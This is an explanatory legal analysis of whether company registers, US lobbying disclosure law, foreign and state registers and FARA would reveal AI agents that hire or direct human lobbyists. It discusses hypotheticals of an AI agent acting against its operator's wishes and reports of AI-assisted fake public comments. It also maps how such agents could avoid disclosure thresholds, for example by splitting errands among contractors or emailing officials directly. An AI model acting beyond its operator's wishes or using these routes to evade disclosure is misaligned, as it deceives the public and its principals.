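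The bill contains two easily confused forms, the first of which is the automated company. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a company could do business through algorithms or AI agents without employees if its name included the word "Automated". *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, adds that the company must declare its automation in its charter and is liable, with its assets, for harm its AI agents cause.

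The other form is a company modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run as software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill requires a company of this form to have a human legal representative for any act that needs a person's signature. The promoter, who sets up the business, must also be human and has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

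Although that liability is "without limit", the draft releases the promoter from it towards outsiders once the company is properly registered and takes over the obligations. If the company hired the woman a year after registering and failed to pay her, the promoter would probably owe her nothing. The human representative would at least be easier to trace, because the draft requires administrators to be human and the company to register their appointment.

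Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call the naming rule for automated companies "a label, not a leash". They object that the bill does not require disclosure of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, so a victim may be unable to work out which company's AI agents caused the harm. Their proposal, the A-corp, would add that requirement. FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), a joint document from Argentine civil-society groups, also objects that the reform obscures who really owns a company.

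The label would still be useful for transparency. A company's name appears on its contracts, and would appear on any lobbying register that listed it as a client. The same government has proposed a lobbying law, which Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Nota del Mensaje N° 178/2026* (2026) presents as a way to make contacts between officials and private interests public and traceable. If both bills passed and the lobbying law required clients' names, a reader of the records could tell from the name alone that a client was automated. But a founder might easily avoid the label by hiring one employee, since Marval describes it as applying to companies that operate without employees.

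### What the Argentine government changed

Sturzenegger defended the bill in the Senate on 24 June, saying there was no reason to think the new companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Twelve people spoke at a committee hearing on 11 August, according to Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, told senators that the old law needed replacing but that the bill served only to let business owners escape responsibility. Matías Álvarez, head of the government's financial intelligence unit, replied that the bill preserved and strengthened the controls on money laundering.

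The government made a partial concession that month. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible party, either a human or a legal person. The newspaper concluded that this ruled out a fully automated company.

Whether the new requirement guarantees a human in the chain will depend on its wording. Bullrich referred at one point to human responsible parties, but then said that the governing body should include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. A legal person may be another company. If that company could also be automated, the requirement would just add another company to the chain.

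A rival bill in the lower house avoids this problem. Under the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, every automated company must name a human living in Argentina who answers for the system's lawful operation. If the post stays vacant for more than 30 days, the administrators and members who allowed this become personally liable for obligations that arose during the vacancy. The company must also identify, in a company file, every human who holds more than 10% of its capital or votes, or who controls it by any other means. The file's non-sensitive data would be open to the public, so a worker could look up a person to sue as well as a company.

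The government's bill was still under negotiation at the end of August (Beraza, 2026, *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*). Culshaw still described it as a bill on 28 September (2026, *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*). It does not appear to have become law since.

### What a company register would show

Suppose the woman in Washington learns that her client is a Delaware LLC and looks it up. The document that creates a Delaware LLC has to give only its name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of a registered agent, who accepts legal papers for it. It doesn't have to name any members or managers, or disclose that an AI system makes the decisions. The registered agent is often a firm that does this for thousands of companies. The woman would know where to send a lawsuit, but little more about who had hired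 her.

Some official records name an individual responsible for a company. The Internal Revenue Service requires a company that applies for a tax number to name an individual as its "responsible party". A bank that opens an account for a company must generally identify one individual with significant responsibility for managing the company. These records are confidential, and they could be misleading for an AI-run company. The founder of a memberless LLC could give her own name and leave the next day. If the company dealt only in cryptocurrency, it might not need a bank account.

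Congress tried to close part of this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. The act required most small companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who their beneficial owners were. The reports went into a restricted government database, so neither the woman nor a legislator's staff could have searched it. A beneficial owner was an individual who owned or controlled at least 25% of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it. FinCEN's rules gave several ways to meet the second test:

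- serving as a senior officer
- having authority to appoint or remove senior officers or most of the board
- directing, or having substantial influence over, important decisions
- having any other form of substantial control

An AI system that made every decision would satisfy the third of these in substance, but it is not an individual, so the company could not report it and would have had to look for humans behind it. A sole member who could replace the software would clearly count, since she would own the whole company. Someone with no share in the company who set the system's goals or could rewrite its instructions would probably count too, because that person has substantial influence over important decisions. The developer of the underlying model is harder to fit into the test if it sells the same model to thousands of customers and knows nothing about this company.

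A memberless LLC might have had nobody to report. FinCEN assumed in its guidance that every company would have at least one individual in substantial control, but an LLC set up the way Bayern describes need not have one. Even a complete report would have given only the individual's identifying details, not whether that person made the decisions or left them to software.

The question now has little practical importance for domestic companies, because in March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting. Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they can leave out beneficial owners who are US persons. An Argentine automated company with a registered office in Delaware might have to file, while a Delaware LLC run by the same software would not. For a short period, Congress had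 partly addressed LoPucki's complaint that American governments cannot tell who controls the companies they charter, but the complaint is now accurate again.

A UK company would have to disclose more. Every UK company must have at least one human director, and Companies House, the national register, publishes directors' names free of charge. It also publishes the names of people with significant control, including anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or exercises significant influence over the company. If a UK company had hired the woman, she could look up a human director's name in a few minutes. She could not learn from the entry whether the director had ever read the talking points, because UK law does not require a company to register that an AI system directs it.

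## Would lobbying registers show that an AI system is behind a lobbyist?

In the United States, lobbying registers would almost never show that an AI system is behind a lobbyist. The federal register names the lobbyist and the paying client, but no form has a field for who or what chose the lobbyist's instructions. Many people who lobby on an AI system's instructions would not appear on the register at all, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act covers only paid individuals who make repeated contacts and meet thresholds for time and money. No court or official guidance appears to have decided how the act applies to AI systems, so any answer has to be based on the act's wording.

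### No client, no lobbying

The LDA defines a client as a "person or entity" that employs or retains someone else, for money or other compensation, to lobby on its behalf (2 U.S.C. § 1602). The phrase covers individuals, state and local governments, and a list of organisations that includes companies, associations, partnerships and unions.

An AI system is none of these. The nearest word is "individual", which federal courts normally read as a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court relied on that reading when it held that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law. But an AI system's operator can be a client, and so can an AI-run company. The act doesn't define "employs" or "retains", so a court would probably borrow from agency law. It would then probably hold that a trade association retains the woman who accepts a listing from its AI agent.

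The other definitions depend on the definition of "client". A "lobbying contact" is an oral or written communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, rules, policy, contracts or nominations. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials. Without a client, there is no lobbying contact, and the act does not apply.

That could easily happen when the AI agent departs from its operator's wishes. The association might owe the woman her $200 even though it never wanted a lobbyist, but owing her the money probably does not amount to retaining her. If the association did not retain her, her meeting was not lobbying under the LDA, even though she argued for the bill. The answer might change if the association later ratified the errand.

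### One meeting for $200

Under the LDA, someone is a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays her for services that include more than one lobbying contact and she spends at least 20% of her time for that client on "lobbying activities" over a three-month period. These activities include the contacts themselves and any research, planning and other preparation for them.

The woman in Washington meets the time test because lobbying takes up 100% of her time for the client. But she attends only one meeting, so she is not a lobbyist. A second visit would make her one, even to the same official, because conversations on different days normally count as separate contacts under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House issue together.

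Even then she would probably not have to register, because the act exempts small amounts. A self-employed lobbyist counts as a lobbying firm, and a firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter. An organisation that employs its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. These limits apply until January 2029, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2026). At $200 an errand, the woman would have to register only if she completed, or expected to complete, at least 18 errands in one quarter.

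An AI agent could instead hire 18 people for one errand each. The association would spend the same $3,600 and have the same number of meetings, but none of the 18 would be a lobbyist. The association would not have to register as an employer of lobbyists either, because the act's definition of an employee excludes independent contractors. The act also has no rule that adds together the contacts of separate contractors. A human organiser could always have done this, but finding, briefing and paying 18 strangers used to take a lot of work.

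The unpaid man who visits a legislator's office at a chatbot's suggestion is even less likely to appear in the register. Nobody has retained him, so he has no client. Free access to an expensive AI system might count as "other compensation", but only if somebody gave it to him in return for lobbying. According to the guidance, even a professional who lobbies for a client without charge doesn't have to register, because there is no income to exceed the limit.

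### What she must say if someone asks

One federal rule does apply to the $200 errand. Section 1609, *Identification of clients and covered officials* (U.S. Code, 2023), covers anyone who makes an oral lobbying contact. If the official asks at the time, that person must identify the client, state whether the client is foreign, and state whether they are registered themselves. The duty applies to unregistered people and to a single paid meeting, whereas agency law lets the person stay silent about the client.

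If the lobbyist knows who the operator is, she can name it. Otherwise, she can give only the account name and admit that she doesn't know who is behind it, which would at least warn the staff that something was odd. She is unlikely to face a penalty for an honest answer, because the act punishes people who "knowingly" fail to comply. They face civil fines of up to $200,000, and up to five years in prison if they also acted corruptly.

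But the staff have to think to ask, and no public register records her answer. The rule for written contacts is weaker. According to the guidance, someone who emails an official must name the client only if the client is foreign.

### What the forms ask

Suppose the woman completes 18 errands and registers, as she must within 45 days of becoming a lobbyist. Section 1603 of the U.S. Code requires her to give her own details, the client's name, address, principal place of business and line of work, and the issues she expects to lobby on. She must also disclose certain criminal convictions and any senior government or congressional job she held in the previous 20 years.

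After that, she files a quarterly report for each client. It lists the specific issues and bill numbers, the chambers and agencies contacted, the lobbyists involved and an estimate of her income, rounded to the nearest $10,000 if it exceeds $5,000. Anyone can read these filings online. Since the end of July 2026, a single website has replaced the separate House and Senate search pages (State and Federal Communications, *New U.S. Federal Website Launches for LDA Report Searches*, 2026).

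If the AI agent's operator is known, the register would correctly show the trade association as the client. It wouldn't show that an AI agent chose the woman and wrote her talking points, but it also wouldn't show if a junior employee had done so. If a register is mainly meant to show whose money is behind a lobbyist, not much is missing.

A lobbyist whose operator is hidden has no true client name to enter. Under the guidance, if firm F hires her to lobby for company P, she lists the client as "F on behalf of P", but she can do this only if she knows about P. Filers must use due diligence, so she should press the marketplace for a name, and if nobody will give her one, she should probably stop lobbying for that account. If she were given an invented name and believed it, the register would show a client that does not exist.

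For an AI-run company, the register would show the company's name. It could also show other funders, because the registration must list any organisation, apart from the client, that contributes more than $5,000 in the quarter to the lobbying and "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling it. Start-up capital can count as a contribution. In one of the guidance's examples, a parent company gives a subsidiary $1 million, and the subsidiary draws on it to pay a lobbyist's salary and rent.

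Suppose a software firm sets up an LLC with $1 million and leaves its own AI agent to run it. The firm is clearly a funder, but whether it actively participates is harder to say, because the guidance describes participation by an organisation itself or by its employees, and an AI agent is not an employee. The better argument is probably that the firm acts through its tool, so if its AI agent picks the lobbyists, the firm has taken part in picking them and should be listed on the form. If the firm handed the AI agent over to the LLC and had no further involvement, it only provided money and need not be listed.

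The rule has a larger gap because the act's definition of "organization" excludes individuals. A wealthy founder could personally give the LLC $1 million, write the AI system's goals and choose the bill it supports without being named on the registration. The developer of the underlying model would not be named either if it only sold the LLC a subscription.

Foreign owners get less privacy, because the registration must name any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of the client, or that directs or finances its activities to a substantial degree. If Argentina's bill became law and an Argentine automated company owned a Delaware LLC, the LLC's US lobbying registration would show the word "Automated" as part of its owner's name. In other cases, a reader would be unlikely to learn that software makes a client's decisions.

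### How an AI agent can take a human off the register

Someone hired only for meetings always meets the 20% test. People who also do other work for the same client may fall below 20%, because an AI agent can take over their behind-the-scenes lobbying work.

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed consultant charges a trade association $200 an hour. In one quarter she spends 140 hours running its conferences and training courses, 20 hours in 40 half-hour meetings with congressional staff, and 40 hours on research, drafting and scheduling for those meetings. In a second version of the case, an AI agent does the research, writes the talking points and books the meetings, and she spends only five hours reading its briefings in place of the 40 hours of preparation.

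| | Consultant prepares | AI agent prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences and training | 140 hours | 140 hours |
| Research, drafting and scheduling | 40 hours | 0 hours |
| Reading the AI agent's briefings | 0 hours | 5 hours |
| Meetings with congressional staff | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Share of her time spent lobbying | 60 of 200 hours (30%) | 25 of 165 hours (15%) |
| Her income from lobbying | $12,000 | $5,000 |

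With the AI agent's help, she is no longer a lobbyist, so she does not have to register. Her $5,000 is still above the $3,500 limit, but that limit only exempts people who would otherwise have to register. Congressional staff would see no difference, because she still attends the same 40 meetings.

The test measures each individual's time, so the AI agent's work isn't added to anyone's total. Clients could already divide the work between people. In one of the guidance's examples, a lawyer who makes lobbying contacts spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25% but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm does not have to register. An AI agent can do the colleague's work for much less money.

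However, checking the AI agent's work would count as lobbying activity, because it is preparation for the meetings. If the consultant spent 15 hours reading and correcting the briefings instead of five, she would reach 35 hours out of 175, exactly 20%, and would be a lobbyist again. The act gives her a small but perverse incentive to check less. A full-time employee who works 520 hours a quarter, by contrast, could spend 100 of them talking to officials and stay just below 20%.

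Other rules might still reveal some of this activity. The consultant must identify the association if an official asks. If the association employs its own lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 a quarter, it must register and include the consultant's fees in its total expenses, although it would not list her name. If she registered in an earlier quarter, she must keep filing reports until she properly ends the registration.

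### AI in lobbying, from 2023 to 2026

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) describes an early test of whether a language model could do this kind of preparation. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 received the title, summary and subjects of a congressional bill, along with a public company's description of its own business. The model had to decide whether the bill might affect the company, explain its answer and give a confidence level. If it answered yes, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

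The model correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company in 75.1% of 485 pairs. Always answering "not relevant" would have scored 70.9%, or about 20 fewer correct answers. The previous model, text-davinci-002, scored 52.2%. Nay took the jump between the two models as a sign that performance would keep improving.

The letters were less impressive. Writing for a drug company about a bill on price negotiation, the model warmly supported the negotiations and proposed nothing that would obviously help the company. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to present them as serving broader purposes. In the next letter, the model asked the government to consider research and development costs when it negotiated. Nay did not test whether either letter would persuade anyone.

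The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but Nay also asked when a helpful tool becomes a key input to law-making, and how to amend lobbying disclosure law once someone has drawn that boundary. He left both questions open. The LDA's time test already draws a boundary of sorts, but it isn't a sensible one because it depends on how many hours the humans work, not on who decides what to lobby for.

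Lobbyists were cautious about AI in 2023, though some had begun to use it for research and first drafts, according to Ackley in *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*. "We don't really trust it yet," said Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy.

Some start-ups now sell most of the preparation as a product. Fed10, founded in 2025, advertises AI agents that read every bill in Congress and the 50 state legislatures, pick out those that matter to a client, draft amendments, and work out whom to call and what to say. YesPress' *Fed10* (2026), the source of this description, is a promotional profile, so it is better evidence of what the company sells than of how well the product works. A client who follows such a call list closely is arguably an AI-directed person, and the work is divided much as in the consultant's case.

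There is no public count of people who have dropped off the register for this reason, and there seems to be no documented case of an AI agent hiring a lobbyist on its own initiative. Registered lobbying is not collapsing. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) reports that federal lobbying revenue reached a record of more than $5 billion in the first year of President Trump's second term.

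### Messages the AI agent sends itself

An AI agent can send emails without a human. An association with no lobbyists could use one to email all 535 members of Congress every week, arguing for a bill in a slightly different way each time. The association would probably not have to register, however many messages the agent sent.

A court could readily treat the emails as the association's own, but that would not by itself create a duty to register, which arises only if some individual qualifies as a lobbyist. Neither the AI agent nor the association is an individual. There may also be no client, since the association has neither retained anyone to lobby nor employed a lobbyist. If it bought the service from a software company, it might count as that company's client, but the company would not be a lobbying firm unless one of its human employees was a lobbyist.

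The more the association leaves to the AI agent, the less likely it is that anyone qualifies as a lobbyist. An employee who approves each email before it goes out is probably making the contact herself, just as she would be if she used a mail-merge program. Her time writing instructions and reviewing drafts would count towards the 20%.

An association that has already registered for other reasons must include the cost of the AI agent in its lobbying expenses. Its reports could still omit what the agent did, because section 1604 requires the association to report the issues its *lobbyists* worked on and the agencies its *lobbyists* contacted. If only the AI agent wrote to the Department of the Interior, the report would not have to mention the department. If the AI agent replaced three employees, reported spending might fall while the number of messages rose.

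### Campaigns that urge the public to write in

The LDA also leaves out most grassroots lobbying, in which an organisation urges members of the public to contact officials. In one of the guidance's examples, a company that wants a bypass built around a city must report the cost of preparing its federal lobbying plan, but not what it pays for advertisements asking residents to write to their representatives. Bloomberg Law lists paid grassroots campaigns among the many forms of influence that federal lobbying reports largely miss. The LDA also excludes written comments in a public rule-making process from its definition of lobbying contacts.

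A dispute in Southern California shows how AI might be used in such a campaign. In June 2025 the region's air-quality regulator considered a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 comments opposing it came through CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology republished. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company. The regulator's board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five.

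When the regulator's staff checked a small sample of the comments, several of the supposed senders said they had never written or authorised them. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that California legislators have asked the state's attorney general to investigate. It is still unclear how many of the comments were sent without the supposed sender's consent, how much of the text AI wrote, and whether the comments decided the vote. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails.

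The LDA would not have applied because the regulator is a regional body. But a similar campaign aimed at a federal agency would not have put anyone on the federal register either. Like the unpaid man with the chatbot, a person who agrees to send a letter that an AI system wrote for her has no client, even though a client may have paid for the campaign that recruited her.

If an AI agent instead paid 1,000 people $1 each to email their senators for the association, each email would probably be a lobbying contact on the association's behalf. None of the senders would be a lobbyist, but if the association were already registered, it would have to count the $1,000 as a lobbying expense.

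### Registers that would give a different answer

No major lobbying register seems to record whether an AI system directs the lobbyist. But several would treat the consultant or the $200 errand differently, because they don't measure lobbying in hours.

The UK's register of consultant lobbyists, created by a 2014 act, has no time test and no minimum number of contacts. It covers businesses that communicate personally with ministers or permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants, for paying clients. If the American consultant moved to London and met a minister, using an AI agent to prepare would not help her stay off the register. She might not have to register if her business did mainly other work and the lobbying was incidental to it. The act places the duty to register on the business, not the individual lobbyist, so a consultancy whose software emailed ministers for clients would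 probably have to register.

In other respects the UK register is much narrower than the American one. It doesn't cover conversations with ordinary members of Parliament and their staff, or lobbyists who work for a single employer. It also covers only businesses registered for value added tax, and registration is compulsory only above a turnover of £90,000. If the errand took place at Westminster, the woman would fall outside the register both because she met a legislator's staff and because she earned so little.

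Scotland's separate register, under a 2016 act, comes closest to covering the errand. It applies to paid lobbyists who speak, in person or by video, with members of the Scottish Parliament, ministers and a few senior officials. It sets no minimum fee or number of hours, so a single paid conversation can be enough. The errand would count only if the woman met the legislator and not just the staff, and her entry would then have to state on whose behalf she spoke. An AI agent's emails would not count, because the act does not cover written messages.

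The EU Transparency Register, by contrast, covers preparation as well as meetings. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, it includes research, position papers and grassroots campaigns that aim to influence EU policy. An association that used an AI agent to write its amendments and organise a letter-writing campaign would be carrying out covered activities even if no employee met an official. Intermediaries must name their clients. The agreement excludes people who act in a strictly personal capacity, so the unpaid follower would still not appear on the register. Registration is required for certain kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners, but is not a general legal duty with criminal penalties.

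American states have their own registers for lobbying state officials, and some would cover people whom the LDA misses. New York has no 20% test. A lobbyist there must register if she expects to receive or spend more than $5,000 on lobbying in a year, so the consultant would pass the limit if she continued her work for a second quarter. California requires anyone who spends at least $5,000 in a quarter on influencing state legislation or regulations, including by urging other people to write in, to file a report even if they don't hire a lobbyist. California's rule concerns state bodies, so it probably would not have applied to the campaign aimed at the regional air regulator.

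Florida has the most useful rule when the operator is hidden. Anyone paid to lobby a state agency there, however small the fee, must register before she starts and provide a statement of her authority to represent the principal, signed by the principal or its representative. A worker who knew her client only by an account name would have to ask the AI agent for a signature. If nobody were behind the account, the agent could provide one only by inventing a person to sign.

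## Would foreign-agent laws cover a person directed by an AI system?

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) would cover many people who don't have to register as lobbyists, as long as a foreign government, company or individual is acting through the AI system. FARA sets no minimum fee or number of hours, and it can apply to unpaid work. But an AI system cannot be the foreign principal. No court or published Justice Department opinion appears to have dealt with a person who takes instructions from software, so anyone applying FARA to such a person has to reason from its wording and from older cases.

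Congress passed FARA in 1938 out of concern about Nazi propaganda. The act does not ban work for foreigners, but people who must register have to report their activities to the Department of Justice. Castrovilla (2023), in *The Inherently Political Nature of the Foreign Agents Registration Act*, quotes the drafters' hope that "the spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propagandists. Amendments in 1966 shifted the act's focus towards lobbying.

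### Who has to register?

A person has to register if she has a certain kind of link to a foreign principal and carries out one of several listed activities for it within the United States. The statute, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, defines a foreign principal broadly in § 611. The definition covers foreign governments and foreign political parties, almost any person outside the United States, and any organisation formed under foreign law or with its principal place of business abroad. A Swiss watchmaker is a foreign principal. An American citizen who has moved permanently to Portugal is one too, because the exception for citizens covers only those domiciled in the United States.

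The act defines "person" to include an individual, various kinds of organisation and "any other combination of individuals", and does not mention AI systems. The word "includes" leaves some room to argue that the list is incomplete, but everything on it is a human being or a group of human beings, so a court would probably not add software. The phrase "combination of individuals" also raises a small doubt about whether a company with no members is a person. It probably is, because the definition lists corporations and organisations by name.

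A person has the necessary link if she is the foreign principal's agent, representative, employee or servant, or if she acts at its "order, request, or under the direction or control". She must also do one of the following for the principal or in its interests:

- engage in political activities
- act as a public relations counsel, publicity agent, information-service employee or political consultant
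- raise or pay out money
- represent the principal's interests before a US agency or official

One meeting can be enough for the law to apply. An activity is political if the person believes it will influence US officials or part of the public on policy, or intends it to. If the woman in Washington thought the $200 errand was a joke and expected nobody to listen, she could deny engaging in political activities. But she would still have represented her client's interests before the government, which the law covers regardless of what she believed.

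### How little direction is enough?

The leading case on the word "request" concerned the Irish Northern Aid Committee, a group that raised money in the United States for Irish republicans. In 1982 a federal appeals court held that someone can be a foreign principal's agent under FARA without meeting the Restatement's standard for agency. The court placed a request somewhere between a command and a plea. It reasoned that agency law determines when an agent can make her principal liable, whereas FARA exists to inform the public, so a looser relationship can justify registration. In 2019 a Florida court relied on similar reasoning when it required RM Broadcasting, which had agreed to broadcast a Russian state-owned news agency's radio programmes, to register as a publicity agent.

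The Justice Department agrees with the courts. Before it proposed revising the FARA regulations in January 2025, three commenters recommended the Restatement's definition of agency. The department's *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations* rejects that definition because even a request may be enough under the statute. In practice, officials look for evidence that the foreign principal gave the person a task, according to the law firm Covington's guide, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act ("FARA")* (2018, last updated March 2026). The department's 2020 guidance lists signs such as whether the principal picked out particular people, how specific the requested action was and whether there was payment.

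The $200 errand shows all of these signs.

It is harder to say whether the law covers a man who visits a legislator's office because a chatbot suggested it. If a foreign principal runs the chatbot, FARA might cover him even though nobody pays him. Much would depend on what the operator set the system up to do. If a foreign ministry had told it to get users to lobby against a sanctions bill, the suggestion looks like a request from the ministry, since it is addressed to one person and names one action. If the chatbot is a foreign company's general product and was only answering his question, he has taken advice rather than acted on a request.

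The distinction between a request and a plea also becomes less useful when an AI system delivers the message. A government that broadcasts an appeal to the American public is making a plea, and nobody becomes a foreign agent by responding to it. An AI system could deliver the same appeal in a million private conversations, each with a specific suggestion for the listener. The courts have not had to decide whether those conversations would count as a single plea or as separate requests.

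### Money and control at one remove

FARA also covers a person who acts at the request of an intermediary if a foreign principal supervises, directs, controls or finances "any" of the intermediary's activities "in whole or in major part". According to a note in GovInfo's *Title 22*, Congress changed the definition to deal with this kind of indirect control.

Suppose the trade association is American but a foreign manufacturer pays for most of its work. The association's AI agent hires the woman, who has never heard of the manufacturer. She could still be the manufacturer's foreign agent if the bill serves its interests. The provision's literal wording might cover her even if the manufacturer's money paid only for an unrelated training programme. An American Bar Association task force recommended that supervision, control or majority funding count only when it applies to the activities in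 question. That would be a sensible limit, but the Justice Department's proposal did not include a general definition of agency.

The AI agent cannot be the intermediary, because an intermediary has to be a person. This rarely matters, since the AI's operator is a person and can be either the intermediary or the foreign principal.

### Exemptions that depend on the client

Covington counted only about 550 FARA registrants in March 2026. Many people ignore it, but the main lawful reason for the low number is the law's generous exemptions.

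One exemption covers private, nonpolitical trade, so it does not help a lobbyist. Another, in § 613(d)(2), covers activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". Under the current regulation, political work for a foreign corporation qualifies if it directly furthers the corporation's genuine commercial operations. It does not qualify if a foreign government or political party directs the work, or if the work directly promotes the political interests of a foreign government or party. If the Swiss watchmaker's AI agent hired the woman to argue for lower tariffs on watches, she would probably be exempt.

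Someone who lobbies for a private foreign client can also avoid FARA by registering under the LDA. The LDA would not require the woman to register for one meeting, but she could apparently choose to do so and file the simpler LDA forms. This exemption does not apply if a foreign government or political party is the client or the main beneficiary of the work. Narrower exemptions cover lawyers who represent foreign clients in official proceedings, and religious, academic and charitable work.

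People who act for foreign operators that aren't businesses are less likely to be exempt from registering. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* summarises 17 advisory opinions in which the Justice Department told people whether they had to register. In one, an American planned to lobby for a foreign non-profit that wanted wider sanctions on fossil fuels. The department told the American to register and rejected the argument that the whole world would benefit. In another, it told an employee of an intergovernmental organisation to register, partly because the organisation was not a corporation. The same would probably apply to someone directed by an AI agent that a foreign campaigner ran from home.

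### From a foreign ministry to a foreign AI-run company

If a foreign ministry ran the AI agent, the woman would have no obvious exemption. The ministry would be making its request through software, as it might through a clerk, and she would have to register even for a single $200 errand. If she gave the legislator's staff a written briefing, she would also have to state that she was a registered foreign agent, even if nobody asked.

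The ministry could avoid this by having the AI agent email Congress directly. FARA places its duties on the foreign principal's agents, who must be persons, so if no human sent or approved the message, there might be nobody who has to register. If the ministry hired a human to send the same emails, that person would have to register.

A foreign company's worker has the same link to her client, but she can often use the commercial or LDA exemption. If the company conceals its identity with an invented American name, she is still its foreign agent, whether or not she knows it.

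The answer is much less clear if the association that wanted only a weekly summary is foreign. One could argue that the messages were the association's requests because its own software sent them, and FARA's broad purpose supports that reading. But registration would give the public the false impression that the association wanted to influence Congress. If a court accepted that the association had made no request, the woman would not be its agent merely because its software had contacted her.

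She might become an agent of a foreign principal by what she said, because § 611(c)(2) covers anyone who "assumes or purports to act as" one, with or without a contract. If she told the legislator's staff that she spoke for the association, she would probably be covered, even though the association had never wanted a spokeswoman. If she mentioned no client, or if the association had dissolved months earlier and its AI agent was still spending the remaining money, she may not have to register.

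A foreign company run by AI is an easier case, because it is a foreign principal regardless of who or what makes its decisions. If Argentina's proposed law passed, an Argentine automated company that hired the woman would be in the same position as the watchmaker. She could use the commercial exemption if the bill affected the company's business. She probably could not use it if the software directed her to promote a political cause unrelated to anything the company sold.

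### What a FARA filing would show

A FARA registration would reveal more about an AI system's role than any lobbying form. Section 612 requires the registrant to file, within ten days, a sworn statement that names every foreign principal and describes the "ownership and control" of each one that isn't a human being. A complete description of an AI-run company would presumably have to mention that an AI system makes the decisions. The statement must also include copies of written agreements and later changes to them, and explain how the registrant carries out the work. The marketplace listing would probably count as a written agreement, as would any messages in which the AI agent changed the terms.

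Only people who cannot use an exemption have to answer the foreign-agent registration form's question about control. A worker who registers under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) instead fills in a form with no equivalent question. The exemption for private clients therefore removes the most informative disclosure in the cases most likely to involve an AI-run company.

An American company run by AI might also act as a foreign agent itself, for example by organising errands for a foreign client. Its registration statement would have to list its directors and officers, and anyone who performs their functions. Most of its officers or directors, or the people who do their jobs, would have to swear to the statement. If software did all of those jobs, nobody could take the oath, so the company could not properly register and would break the law by doing the work.

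### A worker who does not know

FARA's definition of a foreign agent does not explicitly require the person to know whom she is working for. On a literal reading, a person directed by an AI system could have to file a registration statement with the Justice Department naming a client she did not know about.

She would not be a criminal, because § 618 punishes only someone who "willfully" breaks the law or makes a false statement. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, or six months and $5,000 for some lesser violations. Prosecutors normally have to prove that a defendant knew her conduct was unlawful. *DOJ Announces New Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Fines*, a post on the law firm Caplin & Drysdale's website FARA.us, describes how prosecutors used a lobbyist's own complaint to the department that other people were breaking FARA to show that the lobbyist, named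 Bennett, knew the rules. Few people who do odd jobs on a marketplace will have left similar evidence.

Ignorance is a weaker defence if the worker tried to stay ignorant. American courts treat someone as knowing a fact if she believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A worker whose instructions resemble an embassy's press releases should ask who the client is, and should decline the job if nobody will tell her.

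A worker who knows her client only as an account name cannot easily ask the government whether FARA covers her. The Justice Department advises people who are unsure to request an advisory opinion, but under its regulations it accepts requests only about real transactions between named parties. She cannot supply the most important fact, which is her client's identity.

The department can also bring a civil case to make someone register, and does not need to prove wilfulness to win. In 2022 it sued the casino owner Steve Wynn over lobbying for China that he had allegedly done in 2017. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Enters DPAs to Resolve Two FARA Prosecutions* (2024) lists the case among the department's failures. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the department in 2024, following its own earlier decision that the duty to register ends when the agent's relationship with the client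 ends. However, § 612 appears to provide that ending the relationship does not cancel the duty. The woman's errand lasts an afternoon, so her relationship with the client could end more than nine days before her registration is due. In Washington, the department probably could not force her to register after that.

### Foreign models and foreign servers

Using an AI system does not make a person a foreign agent merely because a foreign company trained the model or because the system runs on computers abroad.

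Suppose the American association's AI agent uses a model that a foreign company trained. The developer is a foreign principal, as every foreign company is. But it has not asked the association or the woman to do anything about the bill, and generally influencing how a model writes is very different from asking someone to visit a legislator. If the association downloaded the model for free, the developer is hardly financing a "major part" of the association's work, since anyone else could download it too.

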